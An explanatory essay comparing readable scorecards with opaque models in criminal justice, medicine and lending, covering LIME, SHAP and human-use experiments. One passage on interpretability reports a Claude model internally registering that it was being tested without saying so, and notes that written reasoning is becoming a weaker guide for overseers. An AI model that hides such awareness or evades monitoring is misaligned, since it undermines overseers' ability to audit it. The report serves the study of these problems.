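In two hypothetical neighbourhoods, people have similar ages and criminal records. In the first, 40 per cent commit another crime and the police catch 60 per cent of them, so 24 per cent are arrested. In the second, 50 per cent commit another crime but the police catch only 20 per cent of them, so 10 per cent are arrested. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will rank people from the first as riskier. It will have a higher AUC for arrests than a simpler model without that input, but it will rank the two groups in the wrong order for crime.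 The simpler model would score the two groups alike, which is closer to the truth.

This is a reason to distrust small gains in accuracy from adding predictors, such as the gains in Kentucky, unless someone has checked what the extra predictors pick up. The problem is hard to test on real people because undetected crimes go unrecorded. The study of label bias used records of 25,918 felony arrests but had to simulate the later crimes.

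Simple models have the same weakness when their few predictors depend on policing. All three lines of Wang and colleagues' Kentucky card count past arrests, so a man from a heavily policed neighbourhood can collect points for behaviour that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by counting only arrests and new charges that led to convictions, which spares people who were arrested and then cleared. This doesn't correct for crimes that the police never discovered. A defence lawyer can see that the card counts only arrests and object in court, but neither she nor the judge can work out from the records how many points to take off her client's score.

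## Images, free text and large language models

The formulas in the studies of courts, loans and school grades all used facts that someone had already recorded about each person, such as the number of arrests, which a formula could weight. A hospital that wants to predict risk from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, does not start with such facts. A standard ten-second ECG contains 60,000 voltage readings, 500 a second from each of 12 viewpoints.

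A weight makes sense only if its predictor means the same thing in every case. The voltage 3.2 seconds into an ECG might be the peak of a heartbeat in one patient and the pause between two beats in another. Likewise, if a woman stands two centimetres further to the left for a chest X-ray, a pixel that would have shown rib shows lung instead. The brightness of a single pixel is therefore not evidence for or against disease, and giving it a weight is of little use.

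Single words are only a little better. "Pain" appears in "chest pain since Tuesday", "no chest pain" and "her father had chest pain", but the patient has chest pain only in the first. A formula that counts words can sort documents by subject, but it easily gets such details wrong.

A deep neural network avoids the problem by searching for the same small patterns everywhere in the picture. Its first layer might respond to short edges, the next to curves made of those edges, and a later one to something like the outline of a tumour. Training adjusts millions of weights together to detect these patterns, and few of the weights mean anything alone.

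A simple model can use an image only after someone has measured it, and the model misses anything that person leaves out. The seizure card relies on a neurologist to find named patterns in a recording. Einhorn's formula relied on pathologists to code slides, and they were better at coding the slides than at combining those codes.

### Heart traces, scans and whole records

An implanted defibrillator can stop the faulty heart rhythms that cause sudden death. Doctors decide who gets one mostly by ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. *Sudden cardiac arrest*, a review of prediction methods, puts the AUC of this measure for predicting sudden death at 0.59 to 0.68.

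In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 262,554 ECGs from a Swedish region, linked to death certificates. They tested it on 113,072 ECGs from other patients, which they had left untouched until the journal provisionally accepted their paper. The network's AUC for predicting sudden cardiac death within a year was 0.872, compared with 0.697 for a standard American heart-risk score.

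The American score is a weak baseline because it predicts general cardiovascular risk over ten years. A model that uses the measurements cardiologists already take from ECGs would be a fairer baseline. The review describes such a comparison by Holmstrom and colleagues, whose network reached an AUC of 0.889 and clearly outperformed a model based on conventional ECG markers.

The Swedish network would change which patients doctors consider for a defibrillator. It put 2.2 per cent of the ECGs in a high-risk group, in which the rate of sudden death within a year was 7.0 per cent. The rate was 4.6 per cent among patients known to have a low ejection fraction, but 86.1 per cent of the network's high-risk group were not known to have one. One of them was a 75-year-old woman with a normal ejection fraction who died while waiting for a defibrillator. The network would have put her in the high-risk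 group based on an ECG from a routine visit four months before she first came to the emergency department.

Even so, the high-risk group accounts for only about a quarter of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death. A high risk also does not prove that a defibrillator would help. High-risk patients who had a defibrillator died suddenly 54 per cent less often than Obermeyer and colleagues expected, but doctors had chosen which patients received one, so a randomised trial is still necessary.

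The network also worked elsewhere without retraining. In an American health system, it predicted dangerous heart rhythms with an AUC of 0.822. In a Taiwanese hospital, it had an AUC of 0.767 for distinguishing people who later had a cardiac arrest caused by a faulty rhythm from other patients. The AUC was only 0.582 for arrests with other causes, which suggests that the network had learned something about heart rhythm and not just about general illness.

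#### Lung nodules of the same size

CT screening for lung cancer finds many small lumps, called nodules, most of them harmless. The PanCan score, also known as the Brock score, estimates the chance of cancer from four facts about the patient and five about the nodule, including its size. *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk Stratification* (Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues, 2025) compared the score with a deep network on data from three European screening programmes. The table combines the paper's results with figures from AuntMinnie's *DL algorithm estimates lung nodule cancer risk, reduces false positives*.

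| Nodules compared | AUC of PanCan score | AUC of network |
|---|---|---|
| All, cancer within one year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All, cancer within two years | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Indeterminate, cancer within one year | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Indeterminate, cancer within two years | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Cancers and harmless nodules of similar size | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Across all nodules, the score does almost as well as the network, probably because large nodules are much more often cancerous and size is easy to measure. When the cancerous and harmless nodules are the same size, the score loses its best predictor, but the network can still use details of texture and shape that the score doesn't include. A hospital that looked only at the top row would conclude that the network was not worth using, although doctors most need help with the nodules in the lower rows.

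Antonissen and colleagues also set each method's threshold low enough to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year. At that threshold, the network classed 68.1 per cent of the harmless cases as low risk, compared with 47.4 per cent for the score. They tested both methods on old scans. Antonissen says in the RSNA press release that hospitals still need a prospective study, one that follows new patients.

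#### Medical histories

A medical history is more like tabular data because it consists of named entries, but it can contain thousands of kinds of entry in any order. In *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built TRisk, a network that takes a heart-failure patient's whole record as a dated sequence. It uses 4,124 codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. They compared it with MAGGIC, an established heart-failure score, on 99,382 English patients.

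Their measure was the C-index, which is similar to the AUC. It gives the chance that, of two patients, the one who dies sooner has the higher predicted risk. For death within three years, TRisk scored 0.845 and MAGGIC scored 0.728. If doctors treated a risk above 50 per cent as a prediction of death, TRisk would produce 7,693 fewer false alarms than MAGGIC and miss 2,383 fewer deaths.

MAGGIC was at a disadvantage in this test because the records lacked some of its inputs. They contained no ejection fractions, and 96.6 per cent of patients had no grade for how badly symptoms limit daily life. Rao and colleagues reply that their version of MAGGIC did about as well as MAGGIC has done in other studies, and that adding predictors hardly helped. A forest of decision trees using TRisk's codes reached only 0.754, which suggests that much of the gain came from the order and timing of the entries.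 Old cancers, for example, still raised the predicted risk ten years later. An additive model with a curve for years since the last cancer diagnosis might recover part of the difference, but somebody would first have to work out which histories matter.

The error counts might also differ in a real clinic. Rao and colleagues scored each patient on one random day between diagnosis and the end of follow-up, which for many was the day they died. A patient who lived for a month therefore counts as much as one who lived for ten years. A clinic that scored all its current patients on a single day would find a larger share of long survivors.

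#### When the picture adds little

Networks don't always gain much from images. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a study by Arasu and colleagues in which five networks predicted future breast cancer from mammograms. Their AUCs were 0.63 to 0.67, against 0.61 for a clinical model, and combining the two approaches gave 0.66 to 0.68. A reader can be nearly certain whether an image shows a tumour, but developing one in the next five years is a noisy outcome, and much of what decides it may not be in the image yet.

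### Networks that compare cases with stored examples

Some designers try to keep the accuracy of a deep network while making its last steps readable. In 2019 Chaofan Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, published ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with stored patches from its training pictures. The network divides the picture into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and measures its similarity to the stored patches. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. If a patch of a mammogram has a similarity of 4 to a stored patch showing a tumour edge, and the weight for that stored patch is 0.5, the match adds 2 to the score for cancer. A radiologist can compare the two patches.

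Chen and colleagues tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species. Depending on the underlying network, it was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version, and in two cases slightly more accurate.

The loss of accuracy was similar in a medical task. Mirai is a deep network that uses mammograms to predict a woman's risk of breast cancer over the following years. In 2024, Jon Donnelly and colleagues built a more interpretable version, which finds where the left and right breasts differ most and bases the risk on that difference. Its AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with Mirai's 0.84, and 0.66 within five years, compared with 0.71. A radiologist can look at that place and decide whether the difference comes from the tissue or from how the woman was standing.

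The weak point of these designs is the similarity scores, which a network still computes. The final sum is exact, but the reader has to trust the scores that go into it. A doctor who sees two patches side by side can't tell whether the network matched them by shape, brightness or graininess. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that ProtoPNet's matches could change after ordinary image compression, or after alterations too faint for a person to notice.

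### Networks that must name concepts first

Another design, the concept bottleneck model, uses a network to predict named features, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and a second model to predict the outcome from those features alone. If the second model is a short formula, it can be as readable as the seizure card, with a network identifying the features instead of a neurologist.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 on two tasks. For knee X-rays, the bottleneck model predicted ten features and then used them to predict the severity of arthritis on a four-step scale. Its typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 steps, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so predicting the features first did not reduce accuracy. This is not very surprising, because radiologists define the severity grades largely by bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. For bird species, the bottleneck model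 used 112 features such as wing colour. It got 24 per cent of pictures wrong when its two stages were trained separately and 20 per cent when they were trained together, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

A doctor can also correct a feature and see the result change. When Koh and colleagues replaced the network's values for two knee features with the radiologists' own, the typical error fell from over 0.4 steps to about 0.3. Doctors can't correct an ordinary network this way because it has no separate value for a feature such as bone spurs.

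#### How information leaks past the names

The scores behind the form's labels can pass on information that the labels don't show. Suppose the network rates bone spurs from 0 to 1 and the report prints "no spur" for anything below 0.5. Knees without spurs tend to get 0.1 at a general clinic and 0.3 at a specialist hospital, because the hospital's X-ray machine produces a slightly different picture. A doctor reading the form sees "no spur" for both. But patients at the specialist hospital are sicker, so the second model learns a weight of 5 for this feature. It then adds 0.5 for the clinic's knees and 1.5 for the hospital's, and in a logistic formula that difference multiplies the odds by 2.7.

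Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leakage in 2021. They trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then used a second model to separate odd from even digits based on those two scores. The pictures given to the second model showed neither a 4 nor a 5, so the scores should have been useless, but the model did clearly better than guessing.

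Rounding each feature to yes or no before the second stage prevents that stage from using extra information carried in the decimals. Marton Havasi and colleagues found in 2022 that rounding also tends to lower accuracy, which suggests that some of the unrounded versions' accuracy came from leakage. Leakage may also have raised the accuracy of Koh's bird models, where training the stages together let the outcome shape the features. An organisation that wants an auditable form should therefore judge the design by its accuracy after rounding and check the features against an expert's answers.

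Someone also has to name the features in advance, which rules out anything that medicine has not yet noticed.

#### Turning a network's finding into a named feature

Obermeyer and colleagues wanted to know what pattern their ECG network was detecting. The usual tool, a map of the parts of the ECG that most affect the prediction, shows where to look but not what is unusual there. So they trained a second network to generate artificial heartbeats and used the first to guide it. Starting with a real low-risk patient's heartbeat, the two networks changed the curve step by step to raise the predicted risk while keeping the heartbeat otherwise as close as possible to the original.

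Some of the changes were familiar signs of heart disease, but one was new to the researchers. In one of the 12 viewpoints, the sharp downward stroke at the end of the main spike became slurred. The researchers wrote a short calculation to measure how abruptly the voltage changes there, and this number alone predicted sudden death in both the Swedish and the American data. Its effect was about as large as that of a well-known warning sign. They suspect that scattered scar tissue slows the electrical signal. A small set of heart scans fits that idea, but only tissue samples could confirm it.

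A scorecard could now include an item for the slurred stroke, which a cardiologist could check by eye, but no one would have known to add it without first training an opaque model. The network is still needed, because one new item is unlikely to recover everything it uses.

### Language models as coders

Meehl required machine-readable data, which for most of the last century meant that a person had to fill in a form. Recht points out that large language models now make ordinary written records machine-readable too. These models are very large neural networks trained on text, and they can answer questions about a document or about what to do next.

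A parole board could give a large language model a prisoner's whole file and ask how likely he is to reoffend. The model might answer "about 65 per cent" and add a fluent paragraph of reasons. An outsider can't recompute the number, the reasons may not be what produced it, and rewording the question might change the answer.

The alternative is to use the language model only to fill in the five lines of the parole card from the prisoner's file, citing the page and sentence that support each entry. The published formula then adds up the points. How the model reads the file remains opaque, but its results are small factual claims. If the card lists an arrest under a local ordinance, the prisoner can turn to the cited page and show that the person arrested was someone else.

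Mistakes in coding a nodule's features can still change the estimated risk greatly. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk* gives the example of a 70-year-old woman with emphysema and a family history of lung cancer. If she has a smooth, hazy 8-millimetre nodule outside the upper lobes, the formula puts her risk at 6 per cent. If she has a spiky, partly solid 13-millimetre nodule in an upper lobe, it gives 62 per cent. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on whoever describes the nodule.

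That study tested the division of labour with an image-reading program, which measured the nodules and passed the results to the Brock formula. The formula predicted cancer less well with the program's entries than with the standard ones, though the difference approached but did not reach statistical significance. The program found many more nodules than the original readers, so it caught more cancers but raised more false alarms. A formula fitted to one coder's entries can be less accurate with another's, so a hospital that changes the coder should test the formula again.

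#### Coding compared with direct judgment

In 2023 Denis Jered McInerney and colleagues tried the method on hospital notes. Doctors wrote yes-or-no questions, a language model answered them for each patient, and a linear formula used the answers to predict outcomes such as a return to hospital within 30 days. The formulas predicted about as well as formulas built on reference codes for the same features. Most of the weights also had the sign doctors expected, which is a useful check that the answers captured the intended features.

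In the same year, Josh Magnus Ludan and colleagues compared coding texts with judging them directly. A language model proposed concepts and scored each text on them, and a linear formula combined the scores. Across 12 sets of texts, this method was competitive with GPT-4 answering directly after seeing a few examples, but worse than a smaller language model with extra training on the task. These results provide little evidence about parole or prognosis, because they come from general language tasks in which the text largely determines the answer.

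Language models have done worse when asked to predict noisy outcomes directly. In 2024, André Cruz and colleagues gave 17 models facts about Americans from census data and asked them to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a person had a high income. The estimates ranked people quite well but were badly calibrated, and models trained to follow instructions were overconfident. Katherine Brown and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted hospital patients' outcomes much less accurately than boosted trees fitted to the hospital's own records.

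Current language models are far stronger than the ones in these experiments, and they probably make fewer coding mistakes and better guesses. But even a stronger model can't determine from a single patient's notes whether 12 per cent of the hospital's patients return within a month or 20 per cent do. A formula fitted to the hospital's own outcomes includes that rate automatically. A hospital could also use its past cases to correct a language model's estimates, but it would have to do so again whenever the supplier changed the model.

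#### What the text adds

Coding the notes is worthwhile only if they contain information that the existing columns don't. At a New York hospital system, Lavender Yao Jiang and colleagues trained a language model on doctors' notes and reported in 2023 that it predicted readmission with an AUC of about 0.80, about 0.05 higher than a model using the structured facts from a standard readmission score. The notes therefore held useful information, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of it would remain if the notes were reduced to a few coded answers.

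Errors in a language model's coding of free text reduce how much the text improves prediction. Suppose a prisoner's housing plans, described only in the text, correlate 0.3 with later arrest. If the model's coding of those plans correlates 0.8 with the truth, and its errors are unrelated to arrest, the coded variable correlates 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 with arrest. Including it may still be better than leaving the plans out, as a formula that uses only structured data must do.

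Vague questions cause the same leakage that occurs in concept networks. If the form asks for "attitude, from 1 to 10", the language model's answer can reflect anything in the man's file, including his neighbourhood or his spelling. "Does the file record a confirmed address after release?" leaves much less room for this. The board should also keep every completed form, because a published formula is auditable only if the person it scores can see what went into it.

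### Language models as authors of rules

A language model can also help write a classification rule that then runs without it. In 2023 Chandan Singh and colleagues used one to improve linear formulas and small decision trees for classifying text. When a tree checks whether a review contains a certain phrase, the language model suggests other phrases with the same meaning, and the program keeps the ones that improve predictions on the training data. The finished trees and formulas often use less than a thousandth of the computing resources the language model needs, and both predicted better than versions built without its help.

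Other researchers have used language models where data are scarce. Ricardo Knauer and colleagues (2024) asked them to write decision trees from general knowledge, without any past cases, and on some small data sets these trees beat trees fitted to the data. Noah Hollmann and colleagues (2023) had a language model write short programs that computed new columns from existing ones. Adding these columns raised the predictive model's average AUC from 0.798 to 0.822 over 14 data sets. The new columns were readable, though in that experiment a tabular foundation model combined them.

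People can check a five-line card from a language model without knowing how the model produced it, just as they can check one from RiskSLIM without following its search. If the model has learned an old prejudice and proposes a point for being a recent immigrant, the board can see that point on the card.

Such rules need careful testing, because language models' training text probably includes well-known public data sets and articles about them. A tree that seems to come from general knowledge may partly reflect answers in that text. A parole board should test any proposed card on its own files, preferably on releases that took place after the model was trained.

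### Looking inside a large model

Some of these precautions would be unnecessary if people could read the language model's workings directly. A research team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used to aim mainly to break such networks down into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. The team has since moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because it increasingly has to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

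*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a language model's internal activity into words. The method trains one copy of the model to describe a snapshot of its internal numbers, and another copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must have carried. In checks on one Claude model, the method revealed cases where the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this.

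But the training rewards descriptions for accurate rebuilding, not for being true or readable, so a plausible description could still be wrong. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a borrower couldn't use it to check why a bank's language model had turned her down.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is becoming a poorer guide for auditors to how a model reached its answer. Newer models can solve more problems without writing the steps down, as Lindsey notes of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

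### Where no simple substitute exists

No scorecard can take a scan, an ECG or a page of prose as input. The only simple alternative to an opaque model is for a person to read the material and record the findings as named variables, which a formula then uses to calculate a score. How much a hospital loses by requiring this depends on how much of the useful information the reader can record that way.

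Refusing the network loses little for most lung nodules, because doctors can learn nearly everything they need from size, but it loses more for the doubtful ones. At the threshold that catches every cancer found within a year, the PanCan score would wrongly flag 526 of every 1,000 harmless cases and the network 319. Using the score instead of the network would give 207 more people a false alarm, and some of them would face extra scans and months of worry. For sudden cardiac death, the loss includes patients whom no commonly used measurement would have identified.

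These losses are also easier to avoid safely than a wrong parole decision, because an opaque warning can lead to a test that people can check. A patient whom the ECG network puts at high risk can wear a heart monitor for some weeks before anyone discusses surgery. No test can confirm TRisk's prediction that a patient will die within three years, so a doctor who stopped treatment because of its score would be relying on the score alone.

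Written files differ from images because a person can check a language model's coding of them line by line. A parole board can let the model fill in a scorecard without letting it set the risk rating. The board then keeps most of the benefit of machine reading and loses only what the model might have drawn from the rest of the file. If the board doesn't let the model fill in the scorecard either, its clerks can still do so for a few hundred prisoners a year, but probably not for 50,000 old files that the board wants to use to fit a better scorecard.

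A language model can do open-ended work that no scorecard or other formula can, such as drafting a release plan, summarising 20 years of medical notes or answering a patient's questions at midnight. An organisation that rules out the language model for these tasks must pay a person to do them or leave them undone.

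## Experiments on explanations and on the people who use models

Hospitals and banks that keep an opaque model can try to explain its results afterwards. If the explanations are good enough, these institutions might get the opaque model's accuracy and most of the benefits of a readable one. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both give a short list of predictors with a number beside each.

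### How LIME and SHAP work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. Suppose boosted trees give the man of 23 with three past arrests a 71 per cent risk of another arrest. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of his file, for instance with a different age or one arrest fewer, and runs the model on each. It then fits a short linear formula to the model's answers by minimising the sum, over all the copies, of

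e^(−D²/σ²) × (model's prediction − formula's prediction)²

Here D is the distance between the copy and the real file. The weight falls as D grows, so copies that resemble the man count most. The analyst chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance 2 has 2 per cent of the weight of an exact copy when σ is 1 and 37 per cent when σ is 2, so the explanation may change with the choice of σ.

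*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method that gives each input variable a share of the difference between a model's prediction for one person and its average prediction. If the model uses only age and arrests, their two shares add up to that difference.

| What is known about the man | Model's average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
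| Only his age | 50% |
| Only his arrests | 56% |
| Both | 71% |

If we learn his age first, age adds 10 points and arrests then add 21. If we learn his arrests first, they add 16 points and age then adds 15. SHAP averages over both orders, so age gets 12.5 points and arrests get 18.5, which add up to the full 31-point gap. With 20 predictors there are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, so programs use shortcuts or a sample of the orders.

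Lundberg and Lee prove that only this way of dividing the points meets all three of the following conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing predictor must get nothing, and a predictor's share must not fall if the model changes so that the predictor contributes at least as much in every combination.

SHAP's 18.5 points come from comparing the man with the average prisoner, so they don't show how far the model's estimate would fall if the court struck out his arrests, although he might read them that way. To find out what striking out one arrest would do, someone has to correct the file and run the model again.

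### Whether explanations are faithful

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that no explanation can be completely faithful to an opaque model. If a short formula matched the model in every case, a bank could use the formula instead. A formula that agrees with the model on 90 per cent of applicants disagrees with it on the other 10 per cent.

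An explanation may match a model's predictions but rely on different facts. Rudin imagines an explanation that predicts an arrest because someone is black. It could match most predictions from a model that uses only age and criminal record, since both are correlated with race, but it would misdescribe how the model works. She would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

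Rudin's objection is strongest against a single short formula for the whole model. LIME fits a separate formula near each person's file, so 1,000 applicants get 1,000 formulas, which together can't substitute for the model. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often can't be completely faithful to the model, and that a linear formula may fit badly even near one file if the model is irregular there. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. An applicant would need that figure, because a formula that fits her file may wrongly predict what would happen if she paid off a loan.

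SHAP's shares always add up to the prediction, but this doesn't prove that they are right. Giving the man 25 points for age and 6 for arrests would also account for the 31-point gap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that, despite the proof that the shares are unique, the analyst still has to decide how to value a predictor treated as unknown, and that this decision affects the result.

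Suppose a model assigns a risk of 60 per cent to prisoners with three or more arrests and 20 per cent to everyone else. Half of all prisoners have three or more arrests, but in one district three quarters do. The model does not use district as an input. What should the SHAP explanation be for a man from that district who has four arrests?

- If the analyst averages over people from his district, knowing the district alone raises the average prediction from 40 to 50 per cent. SHAP then gives 5 points to the district and 15 to his arrests.
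- If the analyst treats the predictors as unrelated, knowing the district changes nothing. SHAP gives it no points and gives his arrests 20.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way but often use the second as an approximation. The first way lists the man's address as counting against him, even though the model doesn't use addresses. The second avoids this error, but it can require running the model on impossible combinations of values, such as an age of 19 and a first arrest 25 years ago.

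LIME has an extra source of variation because it picks its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one reason LIME's explanations are uncertain. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that different explanation methods often rank different predictors as most important for the same prediction. A bank could therefore try several methods and send the applicant the list of predictors that reflects least badly on the bank.

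Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's owner can also deliberately make these methods give false explanations. Many of the altered copies combine values that no real applicant has, so a program can learn to recognise them. A lender's program could reject people from one district when a file looks real and ignore the district when the file looks like a test. The explanation would then wrongly indicate that the district doesn't matter. An auditor with the lender's real past decisions could still catch this by comparing applicants from different districts, but a rejected applicant has only the explanation.

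### Turning explanations into predictors

If an explanation describes a model well, we should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer tried this in September 2026 on 13 real datasets with four kinds of opaque model. To test SHAP, they collected its values for many cases and averaged them at each level of a predictor, which gives a curve for each predictor, such as age or arrests. Adding up the curves' values for a new case gives a prediction. They did the same with LIME.

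These are the average AUCs on held-out cases, for datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Source of the predictions | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Curves built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear formula | 0.883 |
| Curves built from LIME | 0.845 |

The SHAP curves carry information. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, the rebuilt predictions became less accurate than predicting the average for everyone. They conclude that an opaque model with explanations compares well with a readable additive model, because the organisation keeps the extra accuracy and the explanations convey nearly as much as the additive model would.

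But the sum of the SHAP curves is itself an additive model, slightly less accurate than the one fitted directly. The opaque models' lead of 0.022 over it comes mostly from combinations of predictors. Separate curves can't show these combinations, so the explanation leaves out much of the reason to use an opaque model.

In the earlier example, patients recover only if their drug matches their infection. A perfect model predicts recovery for a patient with a bacterial infection who takes the antibiotic, and SHAP gives 25 points to the infection and 25 to the drug. For a patient with a viral infection on the same antibiotic, it subtracts 25 points for each. Both lists add up correctly. But the drug's points average zero across everyone who takes the antibiotic, so the curves are flat and the rebuilt predictor gives every patient a 50 per cent chance. Someone who sees only one patient's list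 can't tell that the antibiotic helps with one infection and fails with the other.

The AUCs measure how well the rebuilt predictors rank real outcomes, not how closely they follow the opaque models. The SHAP curves reproduced about 80 per cent of the variation in the opaque models' predictions, and the LIME curves reproduced 54 per cent. LIME's figure rose to 76 per cent when Selbæk and Hammer rescaled its curves, so much of LIME's error comes from understating the size of effects.

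Only a few of the datasets concern people, such as those on diabetes and heart disease. Others concern spam, wine and speech sounds. Selbæk and Hammer say that their test doesn't establish whether people can understand the explanation, or audit or contest a decision. For example, an explanation that uses 40 predictors could score well but be useless to a loan officer.

The researchers also tested other measures of explanation quality by deliberately damaging some explanations. Two popular measures, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few predictors, gave the intact version the better score only about a third of the time. A bank that used those scores to choose its explanations would tend to choose the worse ones.

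### Whether people make better use of a readable model

Publishing a formula avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations, but the people who use it may not make better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about each apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Both versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

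In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who had the eight-fact version with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected the error less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

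In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the groups corrected the error about equally. This suggested that the numbers in the formula had been distracting people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment tested this idea by warning some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people again corrected the error less if they saw the formula, but with it, everyone corrected more and there was no longer a clear difference between the groups.

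These results cast some doubt on one of Rudin's arguments. She notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and that a judge could see this gap if the formula were public. Participants with the two-fact formula could see that it left out bedrooms, but they still didn't allow for them. A judge has more experience and more at stake than someone paid $2.50 to price apartments. Even so, a court that relies on judges to notice what a scorecard omits would be wise to print a reminder on it.

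The experiments compare showing a linear formula with hiding it, so they don't compare a simple model with a complicated one. Participants who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and tended to make the least accurate estimates, possibly because they had too much to read.

#### A test with school and property workers

In the 2022 study *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared opaque models with readable ones. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools, who used models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail, and 168 who worked in property, who used models that predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one opaque model, with or without SHAP, and one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula.

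Participants had to predict the model's answer for one case and name the predictor that mattered most to the model overall. There was no significant difference between opaque and readable models on either task. Participants also found the readable models more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree named the predictor at the top or at the end of a branch as the most important, although a different predictor came first in the ranking included in the instructions.

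With about 160 answers per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. Everyone also received a general description of the model, including how important each predictor was, so even the people with an opaque model had some information about how it worked. Bell and colleagues add that some participants misunderstood the second task and looked for the most important predictor in the individual case.

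The study found no simple trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding either. The best opaque and readable models differed by only about one percentage point in overall accuracy. But if tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, boosted trees would flag houses correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the decision tree. Participants saw a different opaque model, a random forest, which also scored 78 per cent. The study therefore did not test whether people could understand the boosted trees, which had the seven-point advantage.

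### Losing faith in a formula after a mistake

People may also refuse to use a good model. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people tend to avoid an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than a person. This is a particular problem when outcomes are noisy. Users of a parole formula that is right 70 per cent of the time will see it fail within days. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their strange apartments last partly to keep this reaction from affecting the other results.

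In 2018 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing people how a model works would have the same effect. The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals for a bonus of up to £5. They knew that the study's additive model was wrong by 80 bikes on average, and some saw its curves for temperature, time of day and the other predictors.

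Among participants who could only use the model's predictions unchanged, 51 per cent chose the model, compared with 74 per cent of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. Seeing the curves made little difference to this choice, with 64 per cent of those who saw them choosing the model and 60 per cent of those who didn't. People who saw the curves had a lower average error, at 109 bikes rather than 116, but chance could explain that gap. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect that small.

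Participants were shown the curves once, before they chose, and nobody checked whether they studied them. A loan officer who used the same curves every day might learn more from them.

A third group saw every prediction and could change it as much as they liked. Their average error was 100 bikes, compared with 128 for people who could not change the predictions, many of whom had rejected the model and were guessing on their own. The model alone did better than both groups, with an average error of 80. Letting staff adjust a formula can therefore improve decisions if they would otherwise ignore it, but make decisions worse if they would otherwise follow it.

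### When explanations help

Some experiments do find that explanations help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses a study in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI system's help, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which people predicted diabetes more accurately and relied too heavily on the AI less often when they got explanations along with a guided reflection exercise. The exercise may matter as much as the explanations, since the people pricing apartments also did better when something made them look at the case first.

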